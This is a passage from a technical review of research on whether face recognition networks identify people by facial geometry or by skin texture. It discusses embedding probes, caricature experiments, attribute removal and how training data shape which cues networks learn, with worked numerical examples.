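A stricter test would use the embedding of one photograph to predict the landmarks, after a Procrustes fit, in another photograph of the same person taken on a different day. Head pose in the first photograph would then not help the prediction. The baseline should be the average face for the person's sex, age and ethnicity, since these alone allow a fair guess at some proportions.

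Attempts to predict verbal descriptions of face shape from embeddings have had mixed success. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) tested how well 113 attributes could be predicted from FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings, using different people in the training and test sets. Guessing would score 50%. From ArcFace embeddings of CelebA photographs, their classifier detected men with 98.4% accuracy and baldness with 94.0%, but a big nose with only 75.8%, an oval face with 61.9% and narrow eyes with 60.7%. The researchers were surprised that hair and accessories were easier to predict than the more permanent shape of the face.

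The embeddings may still encode facial geometry despite these low scores. Terhörst and colleagues point out that a classifier can fail because the pattern is too complex for it or the training data are inadequate. The labels are also cruder than measured landmark coordinates, since "oval face" and "narrow eyes" are yes-or-no judgements that people may make inconsistently.

### Caricatures of scanned faces

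In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) used laser scans of 70 men and 70 women to avoid the uncontrolled variation of web photographs. They rendered each head from five angles, between full face and 60 degrees, and under two kinds of lighting. A 101-layer face recognition network, trained on 5.7 million ordinary photographs, turned each image into an embedding of 512 numbers.

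The researchers plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with a method that tries to keep similar ones close together. Images of men and women fell in separate regions, where each person's images formed a cluster. Each cluster split into two by lighting, and within each half the images lay in order of viewing angle. A linear formula applied to the full embeddings predicted the viewing angle with an average error of 6.3 degrees for people left out of the fitting. For such people, linear classifiers also identified the lighting in 95.2% of images and the sex in 98.2%.

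They then varied how distinctive each face was:

new face = average face + s × (original face − average face)

With s = 1 the face is unchanged, with s = 1.25 it is a caricature, and with s = 0.25 it is close to average. If Anna's eyes are 2 mm closer together than average, they are 2.5 mm closer than average in the caricature and 0.5 mm closer with s = 0.25.

The table gives the probability that a genuine pair scores higher than an impostor pair of the same sex. Network B is a smaller recogniser that the researchers used as a check.

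| Identity strength | 101-layer network | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.735 | 0.673 |
| 50% | 0.979 | 0.911 |
| 75% | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 125% | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Caricature improved recognition mainly by making different people's embeddings less alike, while similarity scores between images of the same person changed little. At low identity strength, faces clustered by sex, lighting and viewing angle rather than by identity.

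These results are consistent with a network that measures how far a face's geometry departs from the average, but also with one that uses only texture. The formula applies to colour as well as shape, so Anna's caricature has exaggerated colouring as well as closer eyes. Varying s for the shape alone would distinguish between the two.

### Which attributes affect the embedding

Leroy and colleagues, whose average distances between embeddings were quoted earlier, also examined which attributes shape the embedding space. They first compared embeddings of 1,965 people in CelebA, using 40 yes-or-no labels. Labels that rarely change between photographs of the same person, such as "male", affected the distances between people more than changeable ones such as "smiling". Across five recognisers, the correlation between how much a label varied within a person and how strongly it affected these distances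 ranged from −0.57 to −0.66.

They then used an image generator to vary one attribute at a time in 40 artificial people. The attributes were head angle, age, expression, hair colour, illumination and three simple image properties such as hue. For each image, they recorded the direction in which a slight change in the attribute moved the embedding, and compared this direction between nearby embeddings of the same person:

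energy = average of (1 − cosine of the angle between the two directions)

An energy of 0 means that changing the attribute always moves nearby embeddings in the same direction, and 1 means that the directions are unrelated on average. Leroy and colleagues interpret high energy as a sign that the network has learned to ignore the attribute. FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace had the highest energies for contrast and illumination, and the lowest for head angle and age.

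This measure ignores how far the embedding moves. An attribute that always shifted it by 0.001 in the same direction would have an energy of 0, while one that shifted it by 0.3 in unrelated directions would have an energy of about 1. The second would affect similarity scores far more. The researchers checked the measure by retraining ArcFace and AdaFace on images that varied in a single attribute. The energy for that attribute rose more than it did after retraining on any other attribute.

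Head angle, expression and age all move landmarks in the image, but varying them does not isolate the differences in proportion between two people of the same age. The experiment therefore does not show how the networks respond to eye separation or nose length. Leroy and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Ren and others reconstructed faces from embeddings and concluded that recognisers prioritise the jawline and facial proportions over expression and pose. That finding seems to give more support to a role for geometry than the results of Terhörst and colleagues do, but a program that reconstructs faces can also fill in plausible proportions from what it has learned about faces in general.

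### Why a network may not use what a probe can read

A probe can recover information that has almost no effect on the similarity score. Suppose every embedding has length 1, and one direction in the embedding space records eye separation with values between −0.01 and 0.01. A probe can recover the eye separation by giving this direction a large weight, but the direction contributes at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the cosine similarity between two embeddings.

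Viewing angle in the caricature experiment is a less extreme case. A linear formula could predict the angle from the embedding, and changing the angle lowered the scores of genuine pairs. But with unaltered faces, the network separated genuine from impostor pairs almost perfectly across all five angles.

To find out whether recognition depends on a direction, researchers can remove it and repeat the recognition test. If w is a vector of length 1 along that direction and e is an embedding, the altered embedding is

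e′ = e − (w · e) w

In the three-number embeddings from the start, Anna's two photographs are (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), and a stranger's is (2, −2, 1). If the third entry records eye separation, removing it lowers the score between Anna's photographs from 0.89 to 0.80 and the stranger's score against her first photograph from 0 to −0.32. The gap between the two scores widens, so looking only at the drop in the genuine score would be misleading. Researchers need to reset the threshold to keep the same false accept rate, then count how many genuine pairs the system still accepts.

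### Interventions on embeddings

The privacy study *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of removing gender and ethnicity information from ArcFace embeddings. One method, LEACE, removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict an attribute. Afterwards, a linear classifier did no better than guessing at gender, but a small neural network was still right 96.0% of the time, compared with 95.8% before. Removing the directions that a linear landmark probe uses could fail in the same way, so researchers would have to train a new, more flexible probe on the altered embeddings to check that the landmark information is gone.

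The researchers' own method, TEMPER, brought gender prediction close to chance, but the share of genuine IJB-C pairs accepted at a false accept rate of 0.1% fell from 97.6% to 82.4%. The loss of gender information may not have caused this drop, because TEMPER also compresses the embeddings. Compressing them to 22 numbers without using gender labels lowered the figure to 82.3%, though gender remained somewhat easier to predict than after TEMPER. A test of landmark geometry would need a similar control, such as removing the same number of directions that account for as much variation between embeddings but do not predict landmarks.

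Some loss is also unavoidable. Öztürk and colleagues point out that an embedding cannot fully identify a person and be independent of that person's gender. The same is true of a person's usual facial proportions, even if the recogniser identified everybody by their skin.

In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder for each of four recognisers, which rebuilds each of the recogniser's embeddings from a few of 8,192 learned directions. For every LFW pair, they moved one of the two embeddings along each direction in turn, by a distance equal to that embedding's length. They kept the threshold fixed at the level that accepted 1% of impostor pairs before the shift. At that threshold, the recognisers rejected 0.20% to 0.33% of genuine pairs before the shift, and at most 0.73% after a shift along the most harmful direction.

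These shifts were large. Moving an embedding by its own length at right angles reduces its cosine with the original to 0.71, and would typically lower a same-person pair's score from 0.70 to about 0.50. Most LFW pairs can evidently lose that much and still pass a lenient threshold, so the small increase in errors does not show that the directions are unimportant. The effect could be greater on poor images or at a stricter threshold. A shift also preserves the original differences between people along that direction, whereas removing the direction eliminates them.

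The directions that Todorov and colleagues studied in detail corresponded to baldness, smiling, eyeglasses and East Asian appearance, not to facial proportions. They found these directions by searching with written descriptions, and a search for "wide-set eyes" would be easy to add. A landmark detector could then measure whether faces reconstructed from embeddings shifted along the resulting direction had wider-set eyes, and whether anything else had changed. But the autoencoder's reconstructions had an average cosine of only 0.77 to 0.83 with the original embeddings, so they might miss some of the geometry.

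Even removing all information about landmark positions from the embedding would test only whether the final comparison depends on them. A recogniser might use landmark positions in its earlier layers, for example to work out the head angle and find the eyebrows, without keeping them in the embedding. Removing them from the embedding would then have no effect, but warping the photograph could still change the result.

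## Why training might lead a network to use geometry

A recogniser learns whichever cues help it tell its training identities apart. Whether it comes to rely on geometry should therefore depend on how reliable geometry is compared with texture in the training photographs. In small experiments, networks learned to use geometry when their training made other cues uninformative or unreliable. Ordinary photographs contain plenty of useful texture, so recognisers trained on millions of them may not learn to use geometry.

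### Arguments for and against

Two people may have similar skin and equally dark eyebrows, so a network needs some other difference to tell them apart, such as the spacing of their eyes. A large training set contains many such pairs, which is one reason to expect networks to learn fine geometric differences. Another reason is that bone fixes some proportions. The distance between the eye sockets stays the same when make-up, a suntan or dim light changes the face's texture. *ArcFace* explains that training pulls one person's embeddings together and pushes different people's apart, and a proportion set by bone can help with both.

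Alignment makes such proportions easier to learn. *DeepFace* (Taigman, 2014) based the design of an early face network on the assumption that each part of the face lies at a fixed place after alignment. If the eyebrows are nearly always in the same rows of pixels, a simple filter can detect that one person's are 2 pixels higher. But the network can use only the differences in position that remain after alignment, so if the assumption were exactly true, there would be no geometry to learn.

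The main argument against a network learning to use geometry is that it may be able to identify faces more easily from texture. A network can measure the darkness of an eyebrow from one small patch, but it has to combine two distant patches to measure the distance between the eyes. Pose, expression and camera distance also move landmarks by as much as their positions differ between some people. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Humans and marmosets share similar face recognition signatures*, note that texture and appearance can be enough for accurate identification from photographs.

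Once a network can identify people from texture, training does little to make it learn anything else. With the usual classification objective, the gradient on the correct person's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that person. If texture alone brings p to 0.99, the magnitude is 0.01, a fiftieth of its value at p = 0.5. A margin objective such as ArcFace makes a high p harder to reach, so the gradient stays large for longer, but the network can respond by learning more texture cues.

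### A recogniser with two cues

A recogniser with only two measurements shows how these arguments trade off. Suppose it has to decide whether a photograph shows Anna or Beth from a geometric cue g and a texture cue t:

score = w₁g + w₂t

The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out which weights separate two groups best. If the cues vary independently between photographs of the same person, the rule is

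weight = difference between the two people's averages / variance between photographs of one person

Let g be eye separation as a percentage of the height from mouth to eyes, which averages 90 for Anna and 100 for Beth. Assume a standard deviation of 5 between photographs of the same woman, to allow for varied poses and expressions. Let t be the brightness of the eyebrows on the scale from 0 to 255, averaging 60 for Anna and 90 for Beth, with a standard deviation of 10 in steady light. The weights are then

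- Geometry: 10 / 5² = 0.40
- Texture: 30 / 10² = 0.30

The cues have different units, so we can compare their contributions to the gap between the two women's average scores but not their weights. Geometry adds 0.40 × 10 = 4 and texture adds 0.30 × 30 = 9, so geometry supplies 4/13, or 31%, of the gap.

If the photographs are taken in all kinds of light, the lighting shifts the brightness of the eyebrows with a standard deviation of 20. Independent variances add, so the variance of the texture cue rises from 100 to 100 + 400 = 500. Its weight falls to 30/500 = 0.06 and its contribution to 1.8. Geometry keeps its weight of 0.40 but now accounts for 4/5.8, or 69%, of the gap.

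The accuracies in the table assume that both cues follow normal distributions and that the threshold lies halfway between the average scores.

| Training photographs | Weight of geometry | Weight of texture | Geometry's share of the gap | Accuracy with both cues | Accuracy with texture alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady light | 0.40 | 0.30 | 31% | 96% | 93% |
| Varied light | 0.40 | 0.06 | 69% | 89% | 75% |

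Without geometry, the recogniser's accuracy falls by 3 percentage points in steady light and by 14 in varied light, although the women's faces are the same in both. With its steady-light weights, the recogniser would be 82% accurate in varied light. Training on varied light raises that to 89%.

Varied poses, by contrast, make the geometric cue less reliable. If they quadrupled its variance to 100, its weight would fall to 0.10, and geometry would supply only 1/2.8, or 36%, of the gap, even in varied light.

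The rule for independent cues also ignores the possibility that a network could correct the texture cue for lighting. A lamp that brightens Anna's eyebrows also brightens her cheeks. If the light shifted both by the same amount, and nothing else affected the cheeks, the difference in brightness between eyebrow and cheek would vary as little as the eyebrow's brightness did in steady light, and geometry's share would return to 31%. Varied lighting therefore pushes a network towards geometry only to the extent that the network cannot correct for the light. Similarly, a network that could work out the head angle could correct a geometric cue for pose.

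Real recognisers have to separate thousands of people with one set of weights, so a cue's usefulness depends on how much it varies between people relative to how much it varies within one person. Recognisers also combine cues in nonlinear ways, and training may not find the best combination. Still, the rule fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a network trained on faces whose skin hardly varied relied almost completely on texture.

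### Training on faces without texture

If texture did not differ between people, its weight would be zero. Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested what networks learn under this condition in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models*. They fine-tuned (further trained) some networks on face photographs and others on textureless faces that differed only in geometry, then tested each on the other kind.

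The networks tuned on photographs had almost no success on the geometry task, while those tuned on textureless faces readily generalised to textured ones. This would be expected if the first group had learned mainly texture and the second geometry, because adding texture to a face leaves its geometry available, but removing texture takes away the cue the first group relied on. The result is good evidence that learning to recognise photographs does not automatically give a network a general ability to recognise faces by their form.

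Failure on textureless faces is weaker evidence about landmark positions. A network might measure the distance between the eyes in photographs but find the eyes by their dark lashes and irises. It would then fail on textureless faces because it could not locate the eyes, not because it did not use their spacing. The geometry in the task also includes the curvature of the cheeks and forehead, which the network has to infer from shading.

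Lee and colleagues also got networks to use more geometry by training them to recognise emotions as well as identities from faces that kept their colour and texture. This made the networks less biased towards texture, and they generalised well across face tasks. After training on only four people with varied expressions, they could recognise new people, and they did better than standard models trained to identify hundreds.

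One possible reason is that emotion changes the shape of Anna's mouth and eyes but hardly changes the colour of her skin, so a network has to use geometry to recognise the emotion. Once the network has worked out her expression, it can also correct for the expression's effect on her proportions. In the two-cue example, suppose expression caused 16 of the 25 units of variance in the geometric cue. Correcting for expression would leave 9 units, and geometry's contribution would rise from 4 to 10²/9, or 11.1, which is more than texture's 9 in steady light.

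Standard recognisers are not trained on emotion labels. They are also trained on many thousands of people instead of hundreds, and telling that many people apart may require geometric differences that a smaller network could ignore. The transfer test would be easy to run on an existing large recogniser, but nobody has done so, and we cannot assume that the failure of the photograph-trained networks applies at that scale.

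An earlier experiment from the same laboratory supports the idea that texture is easier to use. In *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a ResNet-50 trained on objects had trouble telling faces apart by 3D shape alone when pose and lighting varied. It did better when the faces also had skin colour and moderate texture, but no hair. Because the network had not learned to recognise faces, this shows which cue a general-purpose network can use more easily, but doesn't show which one face training would favour.

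A network that relies little on shape may still be able to learn it. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* raises the possibility that object-recognition networks extract shape well but give it less weight than people do. In earlier experiments it cites, networks learned to classify objects by shape when texture in the training images was absent or uninformative.

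### Learning the arrangement of parts

*Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition* (Jang, Sinha and Boix, 2025) used patterns of four handwritten letters as simplified faces to isolate the arrangement of parts. Each letter filled one cell of a five-by-five grid. In one task, the patterns had different letters in the same places. In the other, every pattern used the letters L, R, N and M, and only their places differed.

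The researchers made 24 patterns for each task, trained networks on up to 20 of them and tested the networks on the remaining four. Each network saw one example of each test pattern and had to match a rotated or shrunken pattern to the right one, so guessing would score 25%.

Jang and colleagues' networks learned to distinguish patterns that differed in their letters and patterns that differed in their arrangement. When the letters were replaced with new ones, accuracy fell sharply on the first task but hardly changed on the second. The researchers then trained networks on patterns that differed in both respects and tested them on each difference separately. The networks did much better when only the arrangement differed. This bias towards arrangement was stronger with a standard classification objective than with one based on distances to each category's average, which is relevant because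 most recognisers learn through classification.

Fisher's rule may explain why the networks relied more on arrangement. Jang and colleagues used 500 handwritten versions of each letter, so the letters varied a lot within a category, while their positions in the grid did not vary at all. When the researchers tested this explanation by randomly shifting each letter's position, the networks relied slightly less on arrangement but still used it effectively. The researchers accept that the low variability of arrangement may be a key reason the networks relied on it.

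The differences in arrangement were also much larger than those between faces. A letter that changed cells moved at least 20 pixels in an image 100 pixels wide, whereas each of Beth's eyes is 2 pixels further out than Anna's in an image of about the same size. The letter experiments show that networks can learn spatial arrangements and prefer them under the right conditions, but those conditions are much weaker in faces.

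Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with faces. They trained networks on rotated and shrunken photographs from FaceScrub, a public face collection, and tested them on computer-generated faces. The networks were better at recognising faces that differed in the positions of their features than faces that differed in the features themselves. Networks trained on objects showed no such advantage, so the changes in position were not simply easier for any network to detect. The photograph-editing experiment by Strehle and colleagues had not ruled out that explanation.

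However, an earlier version of the paper, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024), shows that the feature edits changed the size of the eyes and mouth and the position of the eye corners, so they moved landmarks too. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of geometric difference and cannot show whether face training favours geometry over texture. The training sets were also small, with 70 to 350 people.

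In a further control, Jang and colleagues trained networks only on upright faces of a standard size, which is closer to how developers normally train recognisers. These networks no longer preferred spacing on rotated test faces, but they still strongly preferred it on shrunken ones. Learning to identify people may therefore encourage sensitivity to spacing even without rotated training images. Shrinking a face also removes fine detail, which might obscure small differences in eye shape more than differences in eye position. If so, blurred and distant faces in a training set could lead a recogniser to rely more on geometry.

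Zeng (2025) likewise found that what a network has to learn affects how it treats parts. People developed holistic processing only when they had to use the distances between parts, not when the parts themselves or their general order were enough. Convolutional networks trained on the same stimuli showed the same pattern.

Face training can also make a network's description of one part of the face depend on the other parts. *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers* reports that altering the nose changed the network's descriptions of neighbouring patches, and that these indirect changes alone shifted the apparent identity in face-trained networks but not in object-trained ones. A network has to combine information from different patches in some way like this to measure spacing, but it could also do so to combine their textures.

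### More people and more photographs

A network needs several photographs of each person to learn which cues are stable, and many people to learn which cues differ between them. Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, varied the number of people and the number of photographs per person separately. They trained networks of the same design on 64 subsets of VGGFace2, with 2 to 1,000 people and 1 to 300 photographs of each.

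Accuracy on LFW, where guessing scores 50%, never exceeded 75% when the training set had fewer than ten people, however many photographs it had of each, or when it had fewer than five photographs per person, even with 1,000 people. We would expect this from Fisher's rule, since a training set with few people gives little information about the differences between people, and one with few photographs of each person gives little information about the variance within one person.

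The researchers also tested the networks on the photographs that Abudarham and Yovel had edited. Sensitivity to the critical features, such as lip thickness and hair colour, developed alongside accuracy and, like accuracy, required training on many people and many photographs of each. Eye distance and face proportion are among the non-critical features, so this is some evidence that more varied training leads a network to use the features themselves rather than their spacing. The network may still use geometry, since lip and eyebrow thickness are partly geometric.

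Because accuracy and the ability to recognise a face from different angles developed together, Rosemblaum and colleagues infer that they depend on similar features. But as with the layers that Abudarham and colleagues compared, two properties can improve together without one depending on the other. The largest subset had 300,000 photographs. Repeating the experiment with millions, and with edits scaled to each feature's natural variation, would show whether sensitivity to spacing eventually catches up.

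Their test of head angles shows that training can overcome large movements of the landmarks. In raw pixels, a frontal photograph differed more from a turned view of the same person than from a frontal photograph of somebody else. A network trained on all of VGGFace2 reversed this order, though its embeddings of the same person still grew further apart as the difference in head angle increased. The network must either correct for how turning the head moves the landmarks or rely mostly on cues that change less.

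Training on one kind of image does not necessarily improve recognition of another. In a later study from the same group, *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, training on more upright faces made networks better at recognising upright faces, but their performance on upside-down faces remained low. Turning a photograph upside down preserves both the relative geometry and the texture of the face, so the networks had evidently learned to extract their cues, whatever these were, only from upright faces.

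### Six networks with one design

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks with the same design but different training. Two learned to identify people, one from VGGFace2 photographs and the other from faces generated by the Basel Face Model. Two learned to reconstruct the images in these collections. The fifth learned to recover the numbers used to generate each Basel face, including those for shape, texture, pose and lighting, and the sixth learned to classify objects.

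Guo and colleagues asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different they looked, then checked how well each network predicted the order. No network did significantly better than any other on randomly chosen frontal Basel faces, so the researchers also searched for pairs on which the networks disagreed as much as possible. The two networks trained to identify or rebuild Basel faces did worst on the frontal pairs from this search.

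The ranking also depended on the test faces. When the heads were turned, the network that recovered shape and texture was one of the two best, and the recogniser trained on photographs was among the worst on the randomly chosen pairs. On randomly chosen pairs of realistic faces from an image generator, the recogniser trained on photographs was significantly better than all the others.

The training goal and images can therefore change how a network compares faces even when its design stays the same, as Daube and colleagues' results from five networks also suggested. But Guo and colleagues measured how well networks agreed with people, and a network could agree better with people without relying more on geometry.

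The photograph-trained recogniser may have done poorly on turned Basel faces simply because their smooth skin lacks details that it could use in photographs. Removing shape differences from a set of faces would test more directly how much each network relies on shape, but the results might not hold for current recognisers, which use newer designs and margin objectives.

### One skin on several face shapes

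Some training methods make geometry a less reliable cue to identity. To get more training images, developers sometimes wrap a photograph around several 3D face models, turn the results to new angles, and label them all as the same person, so the shape varies while the texture stays the same. If they assigned the shapes at random and used no other images, everybody would have the same average geometry. The difference between people in Fisher's rule would then be zero, so geometry would get zero weight.

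In *Analyzing the Impact of Shape & Context on the Face Recognition Performance*, Banerjee, Scheirer and colleagues (2022) examined how much this procedure changes a face's apparent identity. They drew sets of 1,000 faces, rendered each with three 3D models at four angles, and compared the images using a ResNet-50 already trained on VGGFace2. The network matched images less accurately when the same texture was on different shapes than when the shape stayed the same. It was therefore sensitive to shape, even though its training on photographs had not specifically required this.

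The effect was larger with a rendering method that kept each 3D model intact than with one that standardised the jaw line. It also increased as the head turned and the profile of the nose and chin became visible. Much of the response may therefore have come from the outline of the face rather than the spacing of the eyes, nose and mouth.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared 3D models that fitted the original face well with models that fitted it less well, judging the fit by 68 landmarks and by texture. The better fit raised the similarity to the original in two of the four groups and lowered it in the other two. For Asian women, the similarity scores were 0.627 with the better fit and 0.592 with the worse one, and for white men they were 0.571 and 0.597. This is weak evidence about landmarks in general, because even the worse-fitting models were among the closest available matches.

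Banerjee and colleagues report that adding such renderings to the training data improves recognition. But the renderings also show each face from new angles, which could outweigh any harm from the wrong shapes, and the training set still includes ordinary photographs with the correct shapes. The improvement therefore does not show that recognisers can do without reliable geometry.

A direct test at full scale would be to train two recognisers on the same millions of aligned photographs, with different distortions. For the first recogniser, the landmarks in every training image would be randomly moved by about as much as landmark positions differ between people. For the second, the distortions would be equally strong but leave the landmarks in place. If the first recogniser was clearly less accurate on unaltered photographs, geometry would be providing information that the recogniser could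 not replace with texture. If the two were equally accurate, a recogniser could do without reliable landmark positions, although one with ordinary training might still use them.
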